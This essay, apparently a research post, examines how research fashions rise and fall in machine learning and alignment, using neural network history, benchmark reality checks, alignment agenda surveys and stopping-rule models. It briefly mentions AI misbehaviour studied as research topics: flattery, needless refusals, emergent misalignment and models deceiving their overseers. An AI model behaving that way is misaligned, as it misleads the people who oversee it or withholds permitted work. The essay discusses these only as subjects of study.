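In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network, with funding from the US Office of Naval Research. The best-known version had one layer of adjustable connections. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who favoured programs that manipulate symbols by rules, published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines can and cannot do. The usual story is that their book ended neural network research for almost two decades.

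One of the problems they studied was parity, or whether an odd number of inputs are on. With two inputs, a single unit adds the weights w₁ and w₂ of whichever inputs are on, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold t. It must not fire when both are off, so t is at least 0. It must fire when only one is on, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed t. But then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the unit wrongly fires when both are on. A second layer solves the problem, but in the 1960s nobody had a good way to train one.

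That difficulty drove people away before the book did. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), which draws on interviews with participants, found that two of the three main American groups had already left the field by 1969. Bernard Widrow's group was applying its techniques to other engineering problems, and a group at Stanford Research Institute had moved to robots that ran symbolic programs. Rosenblatt carried on, but he was short of money. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had chosen symbolic AI. An official at the Office of Naval Research recalled that the office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions.

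The same official, Marvin Denicoff, thought any programme makes 80 or 90% of its progress within a few years. Funders then move their money to the next exciting field, and people complain that they needed only one more year. On this view, a funder can sensibly stop funding an approach even if nobody has refuted it.

Most of the researchers who left did so before the book was published, so its publication can't have caused their departure, although Minsky and Papert's arguments had circulated since the mid-1960s and probably influenced some of them. Researchers had already failed to train networks with several layers, which was a good reason to leave. The reaction after 1969 looks less like learning from evidence. Minsky and Papert had proved results about single-layer machines and added a pessimistic "intuitive judgement" about larger ones, but many readers took the whole book as proof that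 neural networks were useless. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected that enthusiasts had never regarded the single-layer machine as typical, but few people were left to take up his point.

In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, treated the lack of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for their approach. This was weak evidence, since neural networks, the main competitor, had lost their funding and most of their researchers. Papert later complained that more than half of *Perceptrons* was about surprising things perceptrons could do. In *One AI or Many?*, he called the standard history a romantic story that had added a little to the excitement when neural networks returned.

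Olazaran argues that evidence alone never settles a scientific controversy, and that one side wins by gathering more allies and resources. But his own account of neural network research gives evidence a larger role. Researchers left the field when they could not train multilayer networks, and they returned in large numbers after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in 1986 how to do it with back-propagation. Paul Werbos had developed a similar method in the 1970s, but met resistance to applying it to neural networks. The field might have noticed the method sooner if a few more dissenters had stayed.

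The second decline was milder. By the late 1990s many researchers preferred methods such as support vector machines, which were easier to train and to analyse. Then in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network in the ImageNet contest, in which programs had to name the objects in photographs. The right answer was missing from their network's top five guesses 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Within a few years most of the field had switched to neural networks. This is a very clear case of evidence-driven updating, because everyone had used the same test images and other groups could repeat the work.

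Yet the winning network relied largely on ideas from the 1980s. In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker argued that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks need many simple calculations done at once, and graphics chips, originally designed for video games, do these much faster than ordinary processors. She cites a Google project that used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same job with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

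The people who gave up on neural networks were therefore right about what the networks could achieve at the time but wrong about the approach. The same could be true of some alignment agendas. For example, researchers could hardly test debate between AI systems until models could argue. Bad luck is a less plausible excuse for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), since three leading companies devoted plenty of computing power to them. If anything, circumstances favored SAEs, because language models store their activations in a form that suits the method and Google DeepMind gave away hundreds of trained SAEs.

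### When old methods caught up

Machine learning researchers have also repeatedly found that apparent improvements shrank when they tuned older methods as carefully as the new ones.

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) were the most fashionable way of making artificial images in the late 2010s. One network produces images while another tries to tell them from real ones, and both improve through the competition. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the method in 2014, and other researchers soon published many variants. In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2018), Mario Lucic and colleagues at Google compared seven variants on four sets of images, using the same network design for every variant and trying 100 combinations of settings for each. Their main measure was a distance between the statistics of the generated images and those of real ones, so lower scores were better.

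None of the newer versions was consistently better than one from the original paper. On small photographs of objects and animals, that version scored about 58 and the best newer one 55, where lower is better. On faces, one newer version did much better than the original, at 30 against 55, but it was the worst of the seven on handwritten digits. Lucic and colleagues concluded that extra tuning might explain many reported improvements just as well as better algorithms.

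Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom found something similar in language modelling. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, they used automatic tuning to compare newer designs with the LSTM, a network design from 1997. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. A well-tuned LSTM with 24 million weights scored 58.3 on a standard collection of news text. The best published score for a design found by automated search through thousands of alternatives was 62.4, from a network with 54 million weights.

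In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim examined metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together. Papers from the previous four years had often reported more than doubling the accuracy of much older methods. They showed that many of these papers had given the new method a stronger network than the old one, or had used the test images to decide when to stop training. When they compared the methods fairly, with the same network and 50 rounds of automatic tuning for each, the gains over the years were small. A method from 2006 beat all the newer ones on photographs of birds, with an accuracy of about 68%, and the best new method led it by about four points on cars.

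These studies have not solved the problem. In 2025 Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford tested ten optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. Developers of new optimisers had reported training 1.4 to 2 times as fast as with AdamW, the usual choice. When the team tuned each optimiser separately, the best were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million weights, but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, by Andreas Hochlehnert and colleagues, examined small reasoning models the same year. A popular mathematics test has only 30 questions, so a single answer changes the score by more than three percentage points. Changing the random seed typically moved scores by 5 to 15 points, and many of the gains other researchers had credited to reinforcement learning were no larger than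 this variation.

The SAE case resembles these studies in two ways. When Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs on a practical task, newer designs did little better than earlier ones, as most GAN variants did little better than the original. SAEs also did worse than linear probes, as newer language models did worse than the LSTM. In each case, researchers had been competing on a score without comparing their methods with a strong, simple alternative.

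Alignment researchers tested their popular method sooner than mainstream machine learning researchers did. About three and a half years passed between the first GAN paper and the first version of Lucic and colleagues' study, and metric learning went at least four years without a thorough comparison. The first disappointing results for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on practical tasks came out 13 months after the paper by Cunningham and colleagues that helped make SAEs popular. Research in general had sped up by then, so the gap probably overstates how much more self-critical alignment researchers are.

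The consequences also differed. Machine learning researchers usually leave a method because another one beats it at the same task. Lucic and colleagues had shown that most GAN variants were interchangeable, but people kept using GANs because they still made the best pictures. They left some years later, when diffusion models, which make an image by gradually removing noise, started to make better ones. In 2021 Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol of OpenAI reported that a diffusion model scored 4.59 on ImageNet pictures and a leading GAN 6.95, on the measure Lucic had used, where lower is better. LSTMs similarly gave way to transformers, which did the same jobs better.

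No method beat SAEs at their original task of listing a model's concepts without knowing them in advance. Linear probes beat them at detecting a concept that researchers had already chosen. Researchers who left SAEs for probes had partly changed their minds about which question to ask, and a leaderboard can't show whether that change was wise.

### Counting concentration in machine learning

Several groups have measured how narrowly machine learning researchers focus. In 2021 Bernard Koch and colleagues analyzed records from Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to the datasets they used, and found that between 2015 and 2020, people working on a given task relied on fewer and fewer datasets. Twelve institutions had created the datasets behind more than half of all recorded uses. A dataset can become popular because it is good, and methods are easier to compare when everyone uses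 the same one. But a method that does badly on a few popular datasets has little chance of attracting attention, even if it would be useful elsewhere.

In later work with David Peterson, Koch traced this to the late 1980s, when American government funders, disappointed with AI, began asking for measurable progress on fixed tests. Koch and Peterson argue that these benchmarks let outsiders contribute quickly and made success easy to recognise, but eventually produced a "monoculture" in which nearly everyone scales up the same kind of network. Benchmarks therefore protect a field from fashions for methods that don't work, but they also encourage a fashion for avoiding anything that might lower scores for a few years.

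Language researchers see this pattern in their own field. Sireesh Gururaja and colleagues interviewed 26 of them for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023). They described a cycle in which a new method works, people rush to apply it everywhere, and the easy gains run out. They also described some new developments, including the central role of a few shared software libraries, which make it easy to follow the majority and hard to try something the software does not support. Hooker makes a similar point about chips.

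By Khanbayov and Kurban's count, the number of conference papers on language models grew at least tenfold from 2022 to 2025. Rajiv Movva and colleagues studied 16,979 preprints on large language models from 2018 to 2023 and found that half of the first authors in 2023 were newcomers from parts of computer science outside language research. Much of the shift therefore came from people entering the topic, as it did in alignment after ChatGPT. The shift was far larger than any within alignment, but it would be unfair to call all of it herding, since language models had become much more useful.

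### The yearly surveys of alignment

Alignment has no equivalent of Papers With Code. The nearest thing is an annual survey of research agendas, published since 2023, and its editions are hard to compare. *Methodology*, a page on the survey's website, gives the number of links as about 200 in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. It also estimates that the field grows by about 20% a year. At that rate, 300 links would have become 360, so most of the other 440 are presumably there because the reviewers searched more thoroughly.

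The reviewers certainly looked harder. For *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), they searched conferences and preprints, collected every post on the Alignment Forum and read the top 100. They described their rule for including work as "vibes", meaning whether it seemed relevant to them. For the next edition, Arb Research collected more than 3,000 links, including all the papers of about 120 researchers. Language models sorted the links first, and people then checked the results by hand. The reviewers also redrew the categories, saying the new ones depended less on charismatic individuals and more on types of solution.

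| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each entry | About an hour | About two hours |
| Links in total | About 300 | About 800 |
| Main division of the field | Understanding or controlling models | Studying models from outside or inside |
| Full-time staff adjusting companies' models | More than 1,000 | More than 500 |
| Full-time staff on SAEs and related methods | 10 to 50 | 50 to 100 |
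| Listed outputs on SAEs and related methods | 17 | 44 |

The staff estimates are little more than guesses. Taken literally, they would mean that hundreds of people could have stopped adjusting companies' models within a year, which is hard to believe. The apparent growth in SAE staff is uncertain for the same reason. *Sparse Coding*, the survey's 2025 entry on SAEs, puts that staff at 50 to 100 people.

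The share of outputs is more informative than the count. SAEs and related methods made up 5.7% of the links in 2024 and 5.5% in 2025. Their count more than doubled, but so did the total. On this measure, interest in the method barely changed in the year that DeepMind's team retreated from it. Papers take months to write, so the 2026 figures will be a better test of whether others followed. Pragmatic interpretability, which DeepMind's team adopted instead, had only three listed outputs in 2025, though the survey lists much similar work under other headings.

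The monthly share of interpretability preprints with "sparse autoencoder" in the title would be an even better measure. It would not change whenever reviewers redrew their categories, and anyone could run the same search for GANs in the years after 2014. However, it would miss blog posts, including the one in which DeepMind announced its retreat from sparse autoencoders.

The survey also keeps a "graveyard" of inactive agendas, but few of its entries are failed ideas. In 2024 it listed MIRI's agent foundations team (noting that some members were continuing elsewhere), the closed Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, David Krueger's former laboratory at Cambridge, several defunct teams at OpenAI, and one project of Jan Kulveit's group in Prague. Most of these are organisations that shut or people who moved. The 2025 graveyard had three entries.

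Public work on an agenda can also stop and then resume. The 2024 edition of *Shallow review of technical AI safety* listed Anthropic's work on overseeing a model's written reasoning among agendas with no public output that year. In 2025, after the first reasoning models had come out, chain-of-thought monitoring had 17 outputs from a range of groups. Research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general, also had 17 outputs, though it hardly existed a year earlier. The 2025 edition describes it as a new agenda that quickly led to "a stream of exciting work". Alignment researchers can evidently move into a topic within months, but here they were following a surprising experimental result that other groups could repeat.

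### How far the two sets of numbers compare

The machine learning figures come from keywords, citations and records of dataset use across thousands of papers, while the alignment figures come from a handful of reviewers' judgments about how to categorize work. Comparing a number from one set directly with a number from the other therefore can't show which field is more prone to fashion, but shares and rough patterns are still comparable.

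Alignment research looks fairly spread out by topic. The survey divides the field into about 70 agendas, and the four with the most outputs in 2025 (attacking models to find faults, sparse coding, testing capabilities, and reverse-engineering networks) account for about a fifth of the total. This spread partly reflects the reviewers' aim of covering as many agendas as they could, including very small ones. Even so, the field does not look concentrated on one kind of work, since the list includes category theory, human social instincts and the game theory of AI systems. It would look less varied if measured by method, because nearly all the experimental work uses the same few families of language model.

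Alignment looks much more concentrated when measured by who writes the papers. The survey's website lists 43 outputs from 2025 on SAEs and related methods with named authors. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is an author of 12 of them, and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI is an author of another five, so two people helped write about 40% of the list. Nanda supervises many students, and several of his 12 papers criticise SAEs or test them severely, so his name on them doesn't mean that they all share one opinion. But it is unlikely that any two people ever helped write 40% of a year's papers on GANs.

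### Where the fields differ

These comparisons give little support to the idea that alignment is unusually prone to fashion. Mainstream machine learning has had larger rushes, and its researchers have often taken longer to check whether a popular method's gains were real. The more important difference is in what happens after a field makes a mistake.

Part of the difference between alignment and mainstream machine learning is size. When twenty people drop a method in machine learning, thousands of other researchers remain, and some of them will keep working on it in case the majority was wrong. Neural network research survived the 1970s because researchers such as Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and Stephen Grossberg in the United States continued it, often outside AI. In alignment, twenty people may be most of those working on an agenda. The 2024 survey listed two full-time staff at Dovetail, one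 of the groups still working on agent foundations.

Machine learning researchers can also rely on shared tests to bring a neglected idea back. Krizhevsky and his colleagues convinced others that neural networks deserved another chance with their contest results alone. An alignment researcher with an equally good idea for eliciting latent knowledge would have no such contest to enter. She could show that her method works on a model deliberately trained to give wrong answers, but not that it would work on a system that knows more than its overseers. Better proxy tasks would help, although the experience with SAEs shows how easily researchers can focus on a shared score and lose sight of the question it was meant to help answer.

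Commercial feedback also corrects machine learning. A company that adopts a fashionable but useless method ends up with a worse product and finds out within months. Companies get the same kind of feedback on alignment faults that annoy customers, such as flattery or needless refusals, but much less on whether a model would deceive its overseers in a situation that has not yet arisen. Profit can also start fashions, and the prospect of profit drove much of the rush into language models, but a fashion that depends on sales lasts only as long as the product works.

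Alignment compares most favorably with mainstream machine learning in publicly explaining why research directions change. DeepMind's interpretability team published its failed predictions and what it thought were its mistakes, and Redwood Research corrected its own optimistic announcement within the year. Machine learning teams seldom write anything similar when they abandon a method, but they have less need to, because anyone can see why people stopped using GANs by looking at the images. Students who wonder why people stopped working on impact measures have to rely on what the researchers wrote, and most of them wrote very little.

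## How fast should alignment agendas turn over?

Researchers can explain honestly why they left an agenda and still have left too early or too late. Statisticians and economists have studied simplified versions of the choice of when to leave for decades, and philosophers of science have asked how a research community should divide itself between rival ideas. Their models show what the right time to leave an alignment agenda would depend on, though they don't give a specific time.

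### Slot machines and research agendas

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown average payoffs and can play only one at a time. Zollman (2025) explains in *Beliefs and Social Networks* that the player wants to play the best machine as often as possible but has to try the others to find out which one that is. This is the explore-exploit trade-off, and it is hardest when each machine's payoffs vary a lot or the machines are almost equally good.

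In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins found an exact solution to one version of the problem. The player gives each machine a score based only on that machine's own record, and always plays the machine with the highest score. The score, called the Gittins index, is the largest value that any rule for when to stop can give to

E[r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …] / E[1 + β + β² + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the machine's payoffs in successive years, E means the average over all possible outcomes, and both sums run until the player stops. A payoff next year counts β times as much as the same payoff now, where β is between 0 and 1. The index is roughly the best average payoff per year that a player can get from the machine if they can stop at any time.

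Suppose an agenda has a 10% chance of being worth 10 units a year forever and a 90% chance of being worth nothing, and a year's work reveals which. Its average payoff in the first year is only 1 unit, but with β = 0.9 its index is (0.1 × 100) / (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1), or about 5.3. It makes sense to try this agenda before a safe one that pays 5 units a year, because a researcher who finds it worthless can switch after a year.

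With β = 0.5, the index falls to 1.8. β can be read as the chance that the work will still matter a year later. A β of 0.9 then means ten years of useful work on average, and 0.5 means two. People who differ only on how much time is left can therefore disagree about whether to try the agenda at all.

### What slot machines leave out

Gittins's result depends on conditions that don't hold in research. A gambler sees a payoff after every pull, whereas someone working on a hard theoretical problem may see nothing for years and then solve it. Until then, she has to judge progress by weaker signs, such as a partial result or a failure she understands.

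Agendas also differ from slot machines in that they change while nobody is working on them, mostly because AI systems change. Debate between AI systems, for example, became easier to test once language models could argue, through no effort by the people who had lost interest in it. A field therefore needs to reassess its old agendas from time to time, whereas a player following Gittins's rule never has to reassess a machine that nobody is playing.

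The gambler can leave a machine and return later to play as well as before, but a research team that leaves an agenda forgets unwritten details, and its members take other jobs. If rebuilding the team would take a year, it should switch only once the alternative looks clearly better. The same losses would follow from leaving a new agenda later, which is a reason to be careful about joining one.

Finally, Gittins's player has no fixed deadline. If alignment researchers have to finish before AI reaches some level of ability, exploring loses value as the deadline approaches, because they have less time to use what they find. If a team leaves an agenda two years before the deadline and would need a year to rebuild, it probably won't return.

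### When should a team give up?

Suppose an agenda has a 10% chance of being workable. If it is workable, researchers see a sign of life in 30% of quarters, and if it isn't, they never see one. After n quarters without a sign, the chance that it is workable is

0.1 × 0.7ⁿ / (0.1 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.9)

After four silent quarters this is 2.6%. Someone who began at 50% and saw the same four quarters would still be at 19%.

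| Silent quarters | Began at 10% | Began at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2% | 41% |
| 2 | 5.2% | 33% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 26% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 19% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 3.9% |

Both people have updated correctly on the same evidence. If each leaves once the chance falls below 5%, the first will leave after three quarters and the second after nine quarters, more than two years. They differ only in what they believed at the start, though the first might call the second stubborn and the second might accuse the first of following fashion.

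The answer also depends a lot on how often a workable agenda would show signs of progress. If it showed them in 5% of quarters instead of 30%, the person who began at 10% should stay for 15 quarters without any, or nearly four years. The lower rate may be closer to the truth for theoretical work on problems like eliciting latent knowledge. Paul Christiano's return to ARC in 2026, to pursue a plan he gives about a 10% chance, is reasonable on numbers like these. But researchers can too easily excuse any period without progress by saying that their subject is slow, so they should estimate the rate before they start.

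### When twenty teams give up together

Now suppose twenty teams work on the agenda. They all read the same public record, start at 10%, and leave when they fall below 5%. All twenty leave after the third silent quarter.

This would look like herding to an outsider, but no team copied another. Each team weighed the whole record for itself, so it isn't an information cascade either. The outsider could learn this by asking the teams what they had believed at the start and what would have kept them from changing their minds.

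The exit still harms the field. A workable agenda has a 34% chance of producing no result for three quarters (0.7³), so teams that follow this rule will abandon about a third of the workable agendas they try. Once every team has left, nobody can produce the result that would bring them back. If just one team had started at 50%, it would have stayed for nine quarters, cutting the chance of missing a workable agenda to 4%.

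When the other nineteen teams leave, they think the agenda has a 3.7% chance of being workable. If the remaining team worked for six more quarters, it would have about a 3.2% chance of finding a sign of life. A funder that paid for this each time all but one team left an agenda would fund about 46 team-years of work for every workable agenda it rescued, equivalent to funding twenty teams for a little over two years. That seems cheap if the agenda could solve a central problem of alignment, but expensive if it would only improve a tool that already works. The real cost would be higher, because one team will probably produce signs of life less often than twenty did.

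### Dividing the labour

Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that a scientific community can do better if some of its members work on ideas that most of the community expects to fail. He also suggested that ordinary ambition can lead scientists to do this. Suppose ten scientists can choose between a method with a 60% chance of success and one with a 10% chance, and whoever succeeds first takes all the credit. If all ten choose the better method, each has a 6% chance of the credit. A scientist who switches to the worse method alone has a 10% chance. If the better method still has a 60% chance with nine people working on it, and the two methods succeed or fail independently, her switch raises the chance of at least one success from 60% to 64%.

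In 2003 Michael Strevens defended the rule that gives all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He argued that society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing, so giving no credit for it encourages researchers to work where they are more useful.

Alignment has a weaker version of this incentive. A researcher gets credit only if she convinces others that she has succeeded, and they don't agree on what success would look like for the hardest problems. Someone working alone on a neglected theoretical question might solve an important part of it and get little recognition. The incentive also depends on researchers knowing roughly how likely each method is to work, and sensible estimates can differ widely, as with the two people who began at 10% and 50%.

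### Can less communication help?

In Kitcher's model, scientists sometimes work on a method they think is worse because the reward is better. Zollman (2007) showed in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* that a field can also keep pursuing several ideas when each scientist works on the one they think is best, as long as they don't hear about each other's results too quickly.

In his example, four medical researchers estimate the chance that a new treatment is better than the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two optimists try it. The new treatment really is better, but both get slightly discouraging results, which happens 16% of the time. If all four share their results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. All are now below 50%, so nobody tries the new treatment again, and further work on the old one can't reveal the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher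 had seen only her own result, her estimate would have fallen only to 56%, and she would have run another trial.

Zollman then simulated groups of up to about ten researchers. In some groups everyone saw everyone else's results, while in others the researchers formed a ring and each saw only her two neighbors' results. The rings were slower but settled on the better method more often, because a run of unlucky results reached only a few people at a time.

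He returned to the problem in 2010 and found that strong initial opinions could have the same benefit, since people who hold them don't give up after a few bad results. But when he combined strong opinions with limited communication, the researchers kept disagreeing and never settled on the truth. He therefore aimed for *transient diversity*, in which disagreement lasts long enough to protect good ideas and then ends.

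Later work narrowed the result considerably. In the original simulations the old method succeeded 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, so telling them apart was very hard. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) ran the model with many other values. With ten researchers who each made 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new method succeeded 51% of the time, and had vanished by 52.5%. Larger groups also gained little from the ring. When 100 researchers faced the original choice, they got it right 99.12% of the time if everyone shared results and 100% of the time in a ring, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 when everyone shared.

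Limiting communication therefore helps only when a field is small, collects little data and has to choose between options that are hard to tell apart. *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, which changes other assumptions in the model, also concludes that the effect of communication depends heavily on context. Beyond simulations, Zollman reviews several laboratory experiments in which groups of people searching for the best solution to a problem sometimes did better when members saw less of each other's work.

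Alignment seems to meet all three conditions. Many of its agendas have only a handful of staff, informative results are scarce, and nobody can yet test directly which agenda would make a very capable AI safe. However, Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody knows which real communities these simple models describe. Hiding results would also be perverse in a field that already has too few. For example, a student who didn't know about the problems with contrast-consistent search would waste her summer working on it.

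Rosenstock and colleagues suggest better remedies. A field can keep some people working on an idea after it starts to look unpromising, or it can agree on how much data it needs before rejecting one. Either would protect ideas from unlucky early results while letting everyone see all the evidence. But exploration is a public good, as Zollman points out. A researcher who stays with an unpopular agenda gives up her own time and career prospects, while everyone benefits if she finds something, so too few people will volunteer unless somebody pays them to.

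### The two-week check

In the essay announcing its turn to pragmatic interpretability, Google DeepMind's team says it tries to judge within two weeks whether a new direction is working, and drops the direction if it sees no promising signs. The essay recommends that researchers fix the period in advance and, ideally, talk to someone outside the project when it ends. If they want to continue without having found a task that tests their ideas, they should set a limit on the extension and extend only once.

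The team thinks that many researchers persist too long with unproductive work and that few give up too soon. It considers recognizing a great idea harder than sticking with one. It allows more time for slow work, such as designing new kinds of network. It also says that researchers can switch approaches to a hard problem after two weeks without giving up on the problem.

In the stopping example, a workable agenda shows a sign of life in 30% of quarters, or about 5% of fortnights. A fortnight without one lowers the chance that the agenda is workable only from 10% to 9.5%, which is no reason to leave. But a single approach may be much quicker to test. If a good approach would show something within a fortnight 70% of the time, a fortnight with no result lowers the chance that the approach is good from 10% to 3.2%. The fortnightly check is therefore a sensible way to choose between approaches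 but a bad way to choose between agendas.

Google DeepMind's team describes a project that doesn't fit its rule well. Jack Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic supervised the project, which began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers spent a month or two exploring without a clear goal, and eventually found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to correspond to the character. This raised practical questions, such as whether strengthening it would make the model harder to trick. DeepMind's team accepts that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had looked for a measurable task from the start. It thinks Lindsey's team can work this way because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is plenty to find. This exception is hard to apply because many researchers will believe that they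 have good judgement too.

Richard Ngo objected to the reasoning behind the rule more than to the two weeks. He thinks asking how a project will have the most impact, or whether it will prove useful within ten years, steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. One commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Another pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the progress in AI that now worries people.

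David Bau, who runs an academic interpretability lab, sided with Ngo in *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), using a different example. Bau recalls that Galileo showed his telescope to the Venetian senate by pointing it at distant ships, and the senators doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and found the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo had been thinking about the great astronomical questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and revised the post.

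Darwin is a better example against a two-week check than Galileo. Darwin published his theory more than twenty years after he began his notebooks on species, while Galileo worked out that Jupiter had moons within about a week of first seeing them. But both examples come from a list of successes, which leaves out people who followed their curiosity for twenty years and found nothing. The examples therefore show that long, open-ended work can succeed, but not how often it does. DeepMind's team wants part of the field to do such work, though its members disagree about how large that part should be.

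In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the goal of understanding neural networks completely. He agrees with the DeepMind team that a field needs good feedback, but argues that this one has it. In 2022 researchers explained a simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though the comparison is imperfect because his team trained new models designed to be easier to interpret. Gao sees early signs of progress where DeepMind's team saw disappointing results, so they would disagree about when to stop even if they had started with the same beliefs and followed the same rule.

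The claim that most people persist too long is compatible with John Wentworth's complaint that newcomers leave hard problems too soon, because they describe different people. Researchers improving sparse autoencoders regularly had better scores to report, while someone working on ELK could go a year with nothing to show. Incentives keep people too long on work that produces regular results and drive them too early from work that doesn't, so a single rule about persistence can't correct both mistakes.

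### How much time is left?

Google DeepMind's team wants its work to produce results within about ten years. It is uncertain when AI will match human abilities in general, but it thinks two to five years is likely enough to deserve special attention, because its work could make the most difference if AI develops that quickly.

A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* wants ambitious work to continue, partly because there may be more than a few years left. Neither side claims to know how much time remains, but a modest difference in their beliefs about it is enough to change what a researcher should do.

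Suppose a slow agenda takes eight years and then has a 10% chance of producing a result worth 100 units, while quick projects reliably produce 1 unit a year. Suppose also that research matters for the full eight years with probability p, and otherwise stops mattering after one year. The slow agenda is worth 10p on average, and the quick projects are worth 8p + (1 − p), or 1 + 7p, so the slow agenda is better if p is more than one third.

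A researcher who thinks human-level AI is probably decades away, and so puts p at 80%, should choose the slow agenda, at 8 units against 6.6 for quick projects. Another who expects such AI very soon, and puts p at 10%, should choose quick projects, at 1.7 units against 1. They can still agree completely about how promising the slow agenda is. If the second researcher leaves it and the first stays, neither has reason to think the other careless or dogmatic, and an outsider shouldn't take the departure as evidence that the agenda failed.

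Beliefs about when human-level AI will arrive explain only part of the dispute. DeepMind's team says it would want quick feedback even if human-level AI were twenty years away, because it thinks long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps that people can check. Ngo doubts that the most important discoveries come that way. He prefers fundamental science partly because he can't tell whether most other safety work helps or does harm.

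The calculation also gives unfinished work no value once AI overtakes the experts, but that work might still be useful. The same commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argued that a promising agenda is one that could lead somewhere with ten years of effort, "plus maybe lots of AI labour". If AI systems could do the last seven years of the slow agenda in a few months, someone with short timelines could sensibly start it today. She would need to state the problem precisely enough for people to check the AI's answer, and she would need a check she could trust even when AI systems were better than she was at finding its flaws.
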